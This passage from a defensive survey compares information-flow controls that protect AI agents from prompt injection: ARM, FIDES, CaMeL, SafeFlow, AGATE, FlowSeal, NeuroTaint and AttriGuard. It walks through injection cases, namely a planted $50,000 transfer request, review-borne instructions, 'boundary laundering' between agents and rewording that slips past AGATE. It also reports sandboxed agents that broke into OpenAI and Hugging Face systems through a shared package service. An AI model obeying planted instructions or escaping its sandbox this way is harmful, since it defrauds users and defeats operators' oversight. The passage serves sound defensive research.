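For the inbox example, the five trust levels can be numbered: tool descriptions (1), untrusted tool outputs (2), trusted tool outputs (3), user input (4) and system instructions (5). The threshold is then 3. The email that asks for a $50,000 transfer comes from outside, so it starts at level 2. The formatting tool belongs to the company, so its output would have level 3 if nothing else had gone into it.

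| Step | Level of this step's tool | Lowest level so far |
|---|---|---|
| Read the inbox | 2 | 2 |
| Format the message | 3 | 2 |
| Send it to the finance department | requires 3 | 2, so ARM refuses |

Checking only the last step would give the formatting tool's 3, but tracing back through the graph gives min(2, 3) = 2. Routing the text through additional trusted tools doesn't help an attacker, because the minimum of 2, 3, 3 and 3 is still 2.

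The walk also adds little delay. Chinaei measured ARM's complete set of checks at under a millisecond per call on graphs with hundreds of data items, while a call to a language model takes at least a tenth of a second.

ARM can also give each field of a tool result its own level. It would then refuse to send a message to the outsider's address in the contact record but allow a call that used only the name. Somebody has to specify these levels for each tool, or every field inherits the level of the whole record and ARM does no better than a check that ignores fields. ARM also keeps refused calls in its graph and treats the next call as possibly influenced by the refusal.

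ARM can block legitimate work, though Chinaei's three hand-made scenarios don't show how often it would. If the user had asked the agent to forward a summary of the inbox to the finance department, ARM would still refuse, because the untrusted email would be among the message's ancestors.

### FIDES hides untrusted text from the planner

ARM has to track which items went into each call. Because any item in a model's context might have influenced its reply, the cautious solution is to give every reply the lowest trust level of any item in the context. One guest review would then taint every later call the agent made, including those unrelated to hotels.

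Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present a system called FIDES that avoids this by keeping untrusted text out of the context. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the three latest emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack, a workplace chat service. FIDES handles the task as follows:

1. The user's request enters the context with a trusted label. Code wrapped around the email tool labels each field of the result, and marks the subject and body of each email as untrusted.
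2. The harness moves any field that would lower the context's label into a variable in its own memory. The planning model sees only the variable's name, so its context stays trusted.
3. The planning model asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarise the contents of the variable. The harness stores the summary in another variable and labels it untrusted.
4. The planning model requests the Slack message and gives the name of the second variable as the text. The harness substitutes the summary, which keeps its own label.
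5. The harness compares all the labels with the policy for the Slack tool, and sends the message only if they comply.

The final call carries more than one label. The decision to send a message and the choice of recipient came from a trusted context, but the text is untrusted. A strict policy would require all three to be trusted, while a looser one would accept untrusted text as long as the recipient was trusted.

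A strict policy would block the payment request in the inbox, as ARM does. Under the looser policy, if the user had asked the agent to send the finance department a summary of the inbox, FIDES would send it with the payment request included. The attacker would not have caused the call or chosen the recipient, but the department would still receive a stranger's request in a message from the company's assistant. The label protects the agent's next action, but it helps a human reader only if the harness displays it.

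FIDES also applies Denning's rule for secrecy. Its labels can list who may read each item, and only people allowed to read all of a text's sources may read the text. A policy can use these labels to limit leaks even when an injection has influenced a tool call.

Some tasks require the planner to learn something from the untrusted text. An agent that creates calendar events from emails has to find out whether an email asks for a meeting. In FIDES, the harness can restrict the second model to answering yes or no, and a policy may allow that answer into the planner's context. An attacker can still control the answer, but a yes or no can't contain an instruction. The second model then extracts the date and participants into a variable, and the planner passes the variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

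### What FIDES achieved in 2025

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the AgentDojo benchmark with GPT-4o, now an old model. With no policy enforced, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary planner and 21 against FIDES, excluding cases that the researchers judged the benchmark to have scored wrongly. With policies enforced, none succeeded against either.

The policy check therefore provided the security, and the hidden variables mainly helped the agent complete more tasks under the policies. Averaged over the four simulated applications, the ordinary planner completed 84% of tasks without policies and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% with them. FIDES did worse than the ordinary planner on travel tasks, completing 41% against 73%. The policies let many travel tools run on untrusted data, so they did not lower the ordinary planner's completion rate there, while GPT-4o sometimes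 mishandled the variables. With o1, an early reasoning model, FIDES's average lead grew from 8 percentage points to 16.

The perfect security score depends on how the researchers assigned labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks targeted it, so no attack in the benchmark could arrive through a field marked as trusted. A company that labels its own tools has no list of future attacks to work from. The benchmark's fixed attack texts matter less here than they would for a filter, because a policy check doesn't read the text and an attacker gains little by rewording it.

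The score also excludes attacks that changed only what a text said. For example, an email could persuade the second model to return an empty summary, and FIDES would deliver it without breaking any rule. FIDES also guarantees nothing about implicit flow, so an outsider who can see which tools the agent calls may be able to infer something about the secret data behind those choices. Costa and colleagues argue that a rule against implicit flow would be too restrictive, because it would essentially forbid an agent to write anything public after reading anything secret.

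### CaMeL plans before it reads

The planner in FIDES chooses one call at a time. In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, a planning model writes the whole plan in advance as a Python program. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) classifies both systems as versions of the "dual LLM" pattern, in which one model plans and a separate one handles untrusted text.

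*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works. The planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools and the environment, but never a tool's output. When the program needs to extract something from untrusted text, it calls a second model, which has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, records which values each new value depends on, and checks the security policies before each tool call.

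Suppose a user asks for the cheapest hotel near a conference and wants its name emailed to Ana. The program would search for hotels, have the second model extract the prices, pick the cheapest hotel and email its name to Ana. If a guest review contains an instruction to email someone else, it has no effect on the steps, because the planning model never reads the review. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent can follow only the paths already in the plan.

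Untrusted data can still decide which of those paths the agent takes. If the program books a second hotel when the first has closed, a false report of closure will move the booking to the second. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and do not count it as a breach. They also acknowledge a related flaw that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL's interpreter. A variable can keep its trusted label even though its value depends on an untrusted condition, especially when the program skips a branch that would have changed it. This is the kind of implicit flow that Denning described.

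Newer evaluations confirm that CaMeL is secure but slow. *Agent-Sentry* tested it on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a set of more open-ended tasks. CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks, but it scored only 31.0% for useful work, and an average run took 26.6 seconds, about six times as long as with the paper's own system. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL much slower than defences based on prompts or filters, because its programs are typically longer than an ordinary tool call.

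Peters-Gill and colleagues measured a smaller loss with more capable models. They ran CaMeL inside each agent in AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which a team of agents answers questions about industrial equipment. Task success fell by 21.6 points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The two studies used different tasks, so their figures don't show how much of the improvement came from better models.

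Most of the failures happened because the program was complete before any data arrived. An ordinary agent can add a step when it discovers it needs one, whereas CaMeL can take only the steps its planner included. Sometimes a sub-agent could not find data for the requested machine or period and returned data for a similar one instead, and the program used the substitute without detecting the mismatch. The result was a wrong figure with nothing to mark it as wrong, much like the false facts discussed earlier, although no attacker was involved.

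### Labels lost between agents

Agents increasingly delegate work to other agents, and a label that one agent tracks correctly can disappear when it hands data to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each running CaMeL. A user asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The coordinator got the records from a database agent and passed a summary to a notification agent. One record contained an instruction to send the data to an outside address.

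The database agent and the coordinator both treated the record as untrusted, and neither planning model read it. But the coordinator's program pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treats whatever the coordinator sends as its user's instructions. The notification agent's planning model therefore read the planted text as trusted and also planned an email to the outside address, even though every agent had followed its own rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering".

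They also prove that untrusted data can change the whole system's plan in any hierarchy of two or more agents, even if each agent is secure by itself. This requires only that at least one tool returns untrusted data and that some user request can lead an agent to include one tool's result in its instructions to another agent.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each handover into a message and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool output, so tool data must be passed in the variables, which keep their labels and stay hidden from the receiving agent's planning model. In a version of AgentDojo rebuilt for teams of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that succeeded with CaMeL in each agent involved boundary laundering. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL lowered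 task success by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

The test is weaker evidence about current models than those averages suggest. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so the benchmark could not show that CaMeL helps that model. The researchers note that stronger, adaptive attacks might have succeeded.

*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for teams of agents that labels data by the kind of risk it carries. Suppose one agent reads a password, another rewrites the text that contains it, and a third emails the result to an outsider. Each step might look acceptable to the agent that performs it. SafeFlow labels the password as a credential, copies that label across messages and delegated tasks, and delays any irreversible action until it has examined the whole workflow. It then blocks the email because its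 rules forbid a path from a credential to an outside recipient.

Across four benchmarks, SafeFlow reduced the average attack success rate from 69.3% to 12.7%. The agents still completed 89% to 92% of harmless tasks, compared with 94% to 97% without a defence. When Dai and colleagues allowed only three of the seven labels to pass from one agent to the next, attacks succeeded 22.8% of the time. This is good evidence that much of the protection comes from copying labels between agents. However, only one of the four benchmarks is about prompt injection. The others cover harmful requests and risky code, so the results are only indirect evidence about poisoned tool outputs.

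SafeFlow also relies on a language model to assign the initial labels and reconstruct the context of each step. SafeFlow can miss an attack if the model overlooks a risk or the record lacks a link between two steps. When the researchers planted a false claim of authorisation in retrieved text to mislead SafeFlow's model, attack success rose to 15.4%.

### Counting the untrusted steps behind a value

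*Agent-Sentry* treats the origin of data as evidence to weigh, whereas FIDES and ARM apply a fixed rule. Part of that evidence is each argument's depth, which is the number of consecutive untrusted retrievals that led to its value. An account number that the user typed has a depth of zero. One from a web page that an email named has a depth of two, and the user vouched for neither the number nor the page.

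The depth is one of 17 features that a classifier uses to estimate the probability that a call is malicious, so a depth of two does not block a call by itself. Other features include the tools that the agent called beforehand and the share of arguments that came from untrusted sources. The classifier learns from past runs what legitimate work looks like for a particular agent. It allows calls with a probability below 33% and blocks those at 66% or above. Calls in between are checked against a list of values known from legitimate runs, and any still in doubt go to a language model that compares them with the user's request. That model decided only about 3% of cases.

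In some of the benchmark's runs, the user asks the agent to email a person called Lily, while in others an injection tells the agent to write to the same address. A fixed list of approved recipients must get one of these cases wrong. The origin of the address helps tell the two cases apart, because in the first the user named the recipient and in the second the address came only from a tool's output.

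On the researchers' own benchmark, the system allowed 96.4% of harmless runs and blocked 96.8% of attacks. It did worse on the original AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks, where it allowed 69.1% and blocked 91.2%, partly because there were few harmless runs to learn from. The higher figures for these tasks in the paper's abstract, 95.1% and 94.3%, come from a version with hand-written detectors, which the researchers fitted and tested on the same runs.

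The system's main weakness is that it relies on the agent's model to label the source of each argument, and an injection may have influenced that model. To catch false labels, the system searches the untrusted results for each value. For example, it detects when the model attributes an account number to the user but the same number appears in an email. A value that the model has reworded or calculated would be harder to find this way.

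### Chains of individually acceptable steps

An agent is following a maintenance guide that tells it to read a "deployment check" value from a file and copy it into a public internet address record. Both steps are routine, but the value is the server's password, and anyone who controls that domain can read the record. In *AGATE*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use this example to argue that a harness should separately check who authorised each call and where its data came from. An agent may be permitted to use a tool but not to pass a particular piece of data through it.

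For the first question, AGATE accepts permission only from the operator's settings or from an approval that the harness itself recorded. Each approval applies to one exact set of arguments and, by default, expires after 30 minutes or three uses. A note in the agent's memory that the user approved all future refunds therefore doesn't count as permission. The same rule would also block actions based on the forged approvals that Dabirsiaghi found in compacted conversations, unless the operator had already allowed the tool in general.

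For the second question, AGATE stores fingerprints of short passages from what the agent reads. When the agent is about to send something across a protected boundary, AGATE looks for the same passages in the outgoing text.

Zhang and colleagues collected and tried 153 attack chains, many of them without AGATE running, so that total is not the number of attacks AGATE stopped. Their closest test of enforcement used 12 scenarios with simulated business tools. AGATE refused five calls for lack of permission when the operator had approved 22 tools in advance, and 11 when the operator had approved none. The researchers caution that these are counts of interventions, not of attacks prevented.

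The data check made errors in both directions. It refused calls in six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, because legitimate work also copies text from one place to another. In a mailbox scenario, it refused a call, but the agent rewrote the arguments and then called a simulated tool for permanent deletion.

This second error comes from matching text. AGATE identifies data by its wording, so it can lose track of the source when the wording changes. FIDES and CaMeL attach the label to a variable, so the label remains however the second model changes the text inside. They can do this because they control how data moves through the agent, which requires a different kind of planner, whereas AGATE connects to existing harnesses without changes to their code. Cai and colleagues built a tracker, which they compared with FIDES, to try to follow data through an ordinary agent even after a model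 has rewritten it.

### Wrong labels and false values

All these systems depend on the first label being right. Suppose somebody had registered the inbox as a trusted source. The email would start at level 3, the calculation would give min(3, 3) = 3, and ARM would send the payment request to the finance department. The walk back through the graph would still lead to the inbox, but the level recorded there would be wrong. Later steps can't correct the mistake, because the rule only combines the levels it receives.

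A label should reflect who could have written the content, which may differ from who operates the tool. The two are easy to confuse when a company runs the tool itself. Tenable showed that an outsider can put text into server logs, which look like internal data, just by visiting a website. Louck's trusted-tool echo exploits the same confusion. FIDES can use a set of possible writers as the label. If Ann or Ben could have written one text, and Ben or Carol another, the label on a summary of both lists all three.

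*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* places labels, and the code that copies and enforces them, in the trusted computing base, the parts of a system that must work correctly for any of its guarantees to hold. The paper adds that enforcing a policy does not show that the policy expresses what the user wanted. For example, a system can correctly enforce a rule that lets any trusted data reach the payment tool, even if the user wanted to approve each payment.

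A false value can also carry a correct label. A hotel's own booking service is a reasonable source to trust for prices, but it will return a wrong price if an employee enters one. The planted entries in the code graph that Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues studied would also pass if the company had labelled its own database as trusted. If the company labelled the database untrusted instead, its true entries would be blocked from the same sinks as its false ones, an example of label creep. The agent could then act on an entry only with an endorsement based on some evidence that the particular entry is true.

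## How much useful work does strict labelling block?

Strict labelling tends to block more of an agent's work the longer the agent runs, because the basic rule adds restrictions and never removes them. Researchers have found ways to recover some of that work, but most require the defender to trust something extra, such as a second model's judgement or a busy user's attention.

### Label creep

Label creep is the spread of restrictive labels until they block legitimate work. Suppose an agent reads a user's passport record to fill in a visa form, then searches for a restaurant. The passport number is still in the agent's context and could have influenced the search text, so under strict labelling the harness marks the search as secret. A policy that keeps secrets away from outside websites then blocks the search, even though it has nothing to do with the passport.

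Labels can outlast a conversation. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes a command-line shell for agents that stores a label with every file. If an agent writes a file after reading a secret, the file's label will still restrict an agent that opens it in a new session. The shell also labels conservatively. It treats opening a file as reading all of it, and gives everything from one website the same label, even on a site like GitHub that hosts many people's work.

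Some of this caution is justified. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied calls to language models in code from 2,103 families of open-source projects and found that 12% to 14% of the inputs did not affect the output, so most of the labels in those programs were warranted. An agent with a long history probably carries more irrelevant material. In a benchmark that Cai and colleagues built for their own tracker, FIDES-style labels raised an alarm in 94 of 140 cases where nothing had propagated.

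### A simulation of label creep

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how labels spread through a team of agents. The simulation involved no language model. A program generated random tasks as dependency graphs of tool calls, divided the calls among the agents, and tracked the labels. Each agent had a memory, so once it met a restrictive label it kept that label for good. The measure of lost usefulness is

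loss = (calls that introduce a restrictive label or run under one) / (all calls).

Suppose three agents make five calls to arrange a trip, and only the visa form needs the passport data. The result depends on whether agent B can send that data straight to agent C.

| Call | Agent | B sends data directly to C | B sends data through A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the conference dates | A | free | free |
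| 2. Read the passport record | B | restricted | restricted |
| 3. Fill in the visa form | C | restricted | restricted |
| 4. Search for hotels | A | free | restricted |
| 5. Check train times | A | free | restricted |
| Loss | | 2/5 = 40% | 4/5 = 80% |

In the last column, agent A only passes the data along, but its later calls are restricted anyway. A single agent that made all five calls in this order would also score 80%.

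The main tests used 1,000 tasks of 20 calls each, shared among five agents. Loss was lower when more of the possible links between agents existed, with a rank correlation of −0.96 across only nine arrangements. When four of the 20 calls were sensitive, indirect routes added about three percentage points of loss if the agents formed a ring and about five if all messages went through a central coordinator. Both increases are modest compared with the 20% of calls that were themselves sensitive.

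Adding agents also reduced the loss, because each agent's context is a separate compartment. However, someone has to monitor the links between them. If every agent can contact every other, *n* agents have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, so five agents have 10 and 20 agents have 190. A random network of 20 agents with 30% of the possible links would have about 57, and Gregory and colleagues found that such networks can come close to the performance of a fully connected one.

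Giving the sensitive tools to a few specialised agents, such as one that handles all the banking, reduced the loss in every arrangement but never eliminated it, because some calls really depend on restricted data.

The simulation is better for comparing designs than for predicting how much work a company would lose. Its tasks are random, and it counts labelled calls, which a policy may still allow. Checking train times under a secret label is a problem only if the policy forbids sending secret data to the train website.

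The labels in these tests mark secret data, but labels for untrusted data spread by the same rule, so the same arithmetic applies. The table would be the same if call 2 read a guest review and call 3 used it. However, a secrecy policy blocks calls that send data out, while a policy on untrusted data blocks consequential actions such as payments. An agent that browses the web picks up untrusted text in almost every call, so it could lose much of its useful work from the start.

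### Keeping restricted data out of the main context

One remedy is to have a sub-agent read the restricted data in its own context. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), the sub-agent returns its result in a labelled wrapper, and the main agent's label rises only if that agent opens the wrapper. The sub-agent can still use tools, subject to the policy for the data it has read.

This assumes that agents can't exchange data outside the labelled channel. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident at OpenAI in which a similar assumption failed. Agents in separate sandboxes communicated through a shared package service, and eventually broke into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

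FIDES and CaMeL hide untrusted text from the planner by storing it in variables, which lowers the number of tasks they complete, as described earlier. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* reduces this loss with Prudentia, an agent that builds on FIDES. Prudentia shows its planner the labels and policies, and requires it to justify opening a variable before doing so. With o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, an agent with ordinary labels completed 35.5% of AgentDojo tasks without breaking a policy or asking for approval. FIDES completed 50.1% and Prudentia 59.1%.

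Hiding data works best when the plan doesn't depend on it. On a web benchmark where the agent only had to post a comment or upvote a post, Prudentia never needed approval and no attack succeeded. Security depends on labelling each part of the page correctly. The researchers marked users' posts as untrusted and the website's own buttons as trusted, but the trusted label would be wrong if an attacker could change a button.

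### Passing on only the labels that mattered

Another approach is to drop the labels of inputs that did not influence the output. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, give the example of a question about New York's population. A web search returns a trusted page and an untrusted one, and the trusted page is enough to answer the question. Their system works as follows:

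1. The model answers using all the documents.
2. The system removes the documents with the most restrictive labels and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes.
3. If the change is small enough, the model writes a new answer from the remaining documents only, and the system returns that answer with the less restrictive label.

More formally, if *C* is the full set of documents, *C*′ the reduced set, and *U* a score for how well a set predicts the original answer, the system accepts *C*′ when

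*U*(*C*) − *U*(*C*′) ≤ *λ*,

where *λ* is a tolerance that the developer chooses.

The third step provides the security. If the system underestimates an untrusted page's influence, the new answer may be worse, but the page can't have affected it because the model wrote it without the page. The method therefore needs only correct labels on the inputs. Labelling them correctly is still hard for an agent, because if an untrusted page led it to look up a particular trusted document, the choice of document was not fully trustworthy.

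Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 models, which are now very old. On pairs of reliable and unreliable news articles, when a better label existed, the method found one in 57% of cases with the smaller model and 39% with the larger. In about a fifth of the cases where it relaxed a label, it dropped a document needed for the correct answer.

Sightline keeps the original answer and uses the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in the text, to estimate which inputs the model used. This takes one extra pass through the model and doesn't require generating a second answer. In a replay of 120 turns from an agent under attack, Sightline removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels and missed 3.9% of the real influences. A policy that blocked consequential calls labelled untrusted still stopped all 34 attack calls.

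Without a new answer, an error in the estimate can become a security failure. Xu and colleagues prove that an input that receives very little attention can still decide the output, so they offer a statistical guarantee. It holds only if future calls resemble those used to set the threshold, and an attacker who can adapt has a strong incentive to produce calls that differ from them.

### Checking each release

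A harness can also let the agent's context become fully restricted, then check each message before it leaves. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system, FlowSeal, for assistants that hold private records. In one scenario, a man's former wife tries to get his medical diagnosis by asking a colleague's assistant to fill in its part of a shared document. The request looks like ordinary teamwork, so a defence that relies on the assistant to recognise requests for private information can fail.

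FlowSeal's code intercepts every call that writes or shares something. It allows calls to trusted recipients and blocks calls to banned ones. For anyone else, it gives a separate model the proposed message and the private records the agent has read, and the model returns only "safe" or "blocked". This model never receives the conversation, so a persuasive story told to the agent doesn't reach it directly.

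This approach also assumes that the checking model judges correctly. Shim and colleagues prove that no private record can reach an unauthorised recipient unless the checker makes a mistake. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that a model in this role is still vulnerable to adversarial inputs, and an attacker may be able to influence the message being checked.

Across eight kinds of attack, FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the private items. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of five prompt-based defences, which leaked far more under the new attacks. When the researchers replaced the checker with a rule that blocked every unknown recipient, the agent completed none of the harmless tasks, partly because every recipient in the test was unknown and the records' owners ignored requests for permission. A rule that allowed every unknown recipient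 raised completion to 79.4% but leaked 24.9% of private items in the shared-document attack.

The harmless tasks required no private data. When a task did require private data and the owner was willing to consent, FlowSeal delivered the records only 32.7% of the time, compared with 61% to 86% for the prompt-based defences in that test. With FlowSeal, the agent asked for consent less often.

FlowSeal's check is harder to apply to untrusted data than to secrets. A model can compare a message with a list of secrets, but it usually has no list of true facts to check a hotel price against. Raising the trust level of that price requires other evidence, such as independent confirmation.

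### Asking the user

When a policy blocks a call, the harness can ask the user to approve it. Labels block some work that an undefended agent would do, but many agents already ask before every consequential action, and labels let those agents do more work unattended. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* counted the approvals that o3-mini would need in the AgentDojo tasks it completed. The total was 48.2 when every consequential call needed approval, 32.4 with ordinary labels and 18.8 with FIDES.

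Flowsh shows a larger reduction in approvals. Kim and colleagues compared it with a permissive sandbox that required approval for any action it couldn't guarantee to be safe. Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task on office-style work and 22.5 times fewer on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Its task completion rate was also lower, by 7.9 percentage points on office-style work and 9.7 on Terminal-Bench.

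These studies count requests and do not test whether people judge them well. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users approve about 93% of permission requests in Claude Code and pay less attention as requests accumulate. The 93% could mean that most requests are legitimate, but the falling attention is a concern. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) cites a study in which users trusted plausible-looking plans too readily, and recommends asking for approval at the irreversible step rather than at routine ones.

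*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that companies test their own reviewers by occasionally giving them a proposal that contains a significant error and recording whether they notice. The company blocks the proposed action in advance.

Some products ask the user only when the agent is unsure. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists this as an option in Microsoft's Agent Framework. This approach would probably miss many laundered claims, because an agent that has mistaken a planted note for a fact has little reason to be unsure.

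The scope of an approval also matters. If an email lists ten jobs, Prudentia can ask the user to endorse the whole email once, where another agent might ask ten times. But if an attacker has added an eleventh job, a user who skims the email will endorse that too. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) uses narrower approvals for secret data. Each one covers one exact message to one recipient and expires when the message is sent. The approval doesn't change the data's trust level, because permission to share a document isn't evidence that its contents are true.

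Even a correct decision to approve or reject an action has no effect if the software doesn't follow it. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) found that seven of 300 approved actions were never finished, and that four public workflows built with n8n, an automation tool, carried out the protected action after a person had rejected it.

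## Can an untrusted influence be found after the text has been rewritten?

Untrusted influence can often be found after the text has been rewritten, though no published method finds every case. A tracker can compare meanings instead of words, which catches most paraphrases. If the untrusted text only changed a decision, the data reaching the sink may contain nothing to compare with it. The remaining option is then a causal test, which removes or weakens the untrusted text and checks whether the agent still acts the same way.

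These methods matter most for ordinary agents, which read everything into one context, because finding the real influences could reduce label creep.

### Why matching words fails

A tracker that looks for copied passages, as AGATE does, can miss text that a model has reworded. Suppose a guest review states that a hotel is "shut for repairs until June", and the agent tells the user that no rooms will be free there before summer. The two statements share no distinctive words, so the search finds nothing. A translation would share even less. Accepting weaker matches would produce false matches, because two unrelated texts about one hotel will both contain its name, its street and many ordinary phrases.

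An implicit flow may leave no text to match. In an example from Cai and colleagues, an email that looks like a policy update leads an agent to forward a customer's message. The forwarded message contains no text from that email.

### How NeuroTaint traces an influence

Cai and colleagues released a tracker called NeuroTaint in April 2026. It works from the log of a finished run, which includes the tool calls, their results, the model's reasoning and any use of memory. Suppose an agent researching battery recycling reads a web page, summarises it and writes a memo. The page states that one plant recovers 95% of the lithium in old batteries, and the memo says that nearly all the lithium can be reclaimed. To find out whether the memo drew on the page, NeuroTaint goes through four steps:

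1. It builds a provenance graph of the tool calls and labels each link with its original source. A path from the page to the memo shows that the page could have influenced it.
2. It looks for the page's wording in the memo. Where possible, it also adds a unique code to the page when the agent fetches it, and any copy of that code in the memo is strong evidence of a flow.
3. It compares meanings. A small language model turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. One relevant sentence can be lost in a long page, so NeuroTaint also compares the memo with the page a few sentences at a time.
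4. If it still finds no trace, it replaces the page with neutral text, such as a notice that the search found nothing relevant. A language model then judges whether the agent would still have written the same memo. If not, NeuroTaint reports an implicit flow.

For the third step, if **a** and **b** are the two embeddings, their similarity is

sim(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖),

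which is 1 when they point in the same direction. NeuroTaint normally counts 0.60 or more as a match.

In the prompt that the paper prints for the fourth step, the judging model reads both versions of the history and predicts what the agent would have done. The prediction can be wrong, and its confidence score is only the model's own estimate.

The same method works across sessions. Suppose the agent saves its summary on Monday and writes the memo on Thursday. NeuroTaint stores the page's label with the summary and writes the graph to disk when the session ends. When the agent retrieves the summary on Thursday, the label comes back with it and restores the path from the page to the memo. Retrieving the summary doesn't raise an alarm, because the checks run only when the agent uses a sink, here the tool that writes the memo. A program that copied the summary's text without its label would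 break the path.

### Results on TaintBench

Cai and colleagues also built TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. Half of the scenarios contain a real flow from a source to a sink. NeuroTaint reported 203 flows, of which 187 were real, and missed 13. Its precision, the share of its reports that were correct, was therefore 187/203 = 0.921. Its recall, the share of real flows that it found, was 187/200 = 0.935. The F1 score combines the two:

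F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.928.

FIDES, which hides untrusted text from its planner, had a precision of 0.505, a recall of 0.540 and an F1 score of 0.522. The gap was largest where the flow went outside the session or left no text behind.

| Kind of real flow | Found by NeuroTaint | Found by FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded over several steps | 35 of 42 | 31 of 42 |
| Reused in a later session or by another agent | 28 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
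| Changed only the agent's decision | 37 of 40 | 17 of 40 |

The comparison is not a good guide to which system protects an agent better. FIDES had a lower F1 score than the 0.667 a program would get by raising an alarm in all 400 scenarios. But FIDES was designed to stop actions at run time, and the benchmark scores it as a detector that reports a flow whenever there is a path from source to sink. F1 gives unnecessary stops and missed flows the same weight, although an unnecessary stop may require the user to approve the action, while a missed flow may lose money. NeuroTaint audits the log after the agent has acted, so it doesn't prevent any actions. Its audit takes a quarter of a second on average, so it could perhaps run before each sink call, but Cai and colleagues did not test that.

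Some of FIDES's misses may also come from the test setup. It reported no flows on four of the 20 frameworks, although they contained 40 real ones. The paper doesn't explain this, but a poor fit between FIDES and those frameworks could be responsible. Without those four frameworks, its F1 score rises to about 0.58. FIDES also missed most cross-session flows because its labels disappeared when the first session ended. This is fixable, since Flowsh already stores a label with every file.

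The researchers designed the benchmark around the same kinds of flow that NeuroTaint was built to find. On two benchmarks from other groups, the systems scored almost the same, with both above 0.99 on InjecAgent and at 0.760 on part of ToolEmu, a benchmark of risky tool use. These two benchmarks count unsafe actions and don't check where the data came from, so the scores don't show which system traces data better.

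There is also reason to doubt the precision figure. In the paper, "safe-control policies" used a similarity threshold of 0.95 instead of the usual 0.60. If this refers to the scenarios with no real flow, NeuroTaint was tested more leniently in the cases where it could raise a false alarm.

The other reason is that NeuroTaint raised a false alarm in all 14 scenarios where the final text only shared a topic with an untrusted source. In the battery example, the agent might have taken the recovery rate from a government report that the web page happened to repeat. The memo would then match the page in meaning without having drawn on it. If half of the 200 scenarios without a flow had been like this, NeuroTaint's precision would have been about 0.65. Research agents usually read several pages on one topic, so they would probably produce many such cases. Wang and colleagues call a path a "candidate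 link" when content may have passed along it but support for this has not been established. A match in meaning is often evidence of only a candidate link.

The main test used GPT-4.1 mini, an old model. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547. Much of that drop may reflect safer behavior by the agent, because a more capable agent sometimes refuses to pass the content on, and the benchmark still counts the flow as missed.

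### AttriGuard weakens the tool outputs

A run-time defence has to test for influence before the agent acts. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this by running each step twice. The agent first proposes a tool call as usual. AttriGuard then gives the same model the same history, but with every tool output rewritten to sound less like a command, and checks whether the model proposes the call again.

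The rewriting has three levels. The first turns structured data into plain sentences. The second also turns instructions into reports, so a demand to send a document becomes a statement that the text contains such a demand. The third also weakens claims that an action is necessary. All three levels should preserve the facts, so an agent that needs a price or a date can still find it.

The quantity that He and colleagues would like to measure is the control effect of the tool outputs on a call *c*,

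CE(*c*) = log *p*(*c*) − log *p*₀(*c*),

where *p* is the probability of the call with the original outputs and *p*₀ its probability when the outputs supply facts but no pressure to act. Commercial models usually don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard settles for whether the call reappears. If the tool is the same but the arguments differ, another model judges whether the original call still fits the user's task. AttriGuard blocks a call that doesn't survive and tells the agent to return to that task.

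The agent acts on the original outputs, and the rewritten ones serve only as a check. When He and colleagues had the agent work from the rewritten outputs alone, it completed 61.8% of ordinary tasks, compared with 70.6% for the full system.

None of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo succeeded against any of the four models. Adaptive attackers, with up to 200 attempts at each of 61 cases, succeeded in 6.6% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9.8% against Llama 3.3 70B. Allowing 500 attempts against the Gemini model didn't raise the success rate. All the successful attacks got the agent to visit a particular website. The agent could easily have visited that site anyway as part of its research, so the text didn't need to sound like a command.

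Each time the agent proposes a tool call, the check runs the agent a second time. It also calls a model to rewrite new outputs and sometimes calls the judge. With the check, tasks took about three times as long, going from 11 to 32 seconds with Gemini and from 14 to 41 seconds with Llama.

### CausalArmor removes one source at a time

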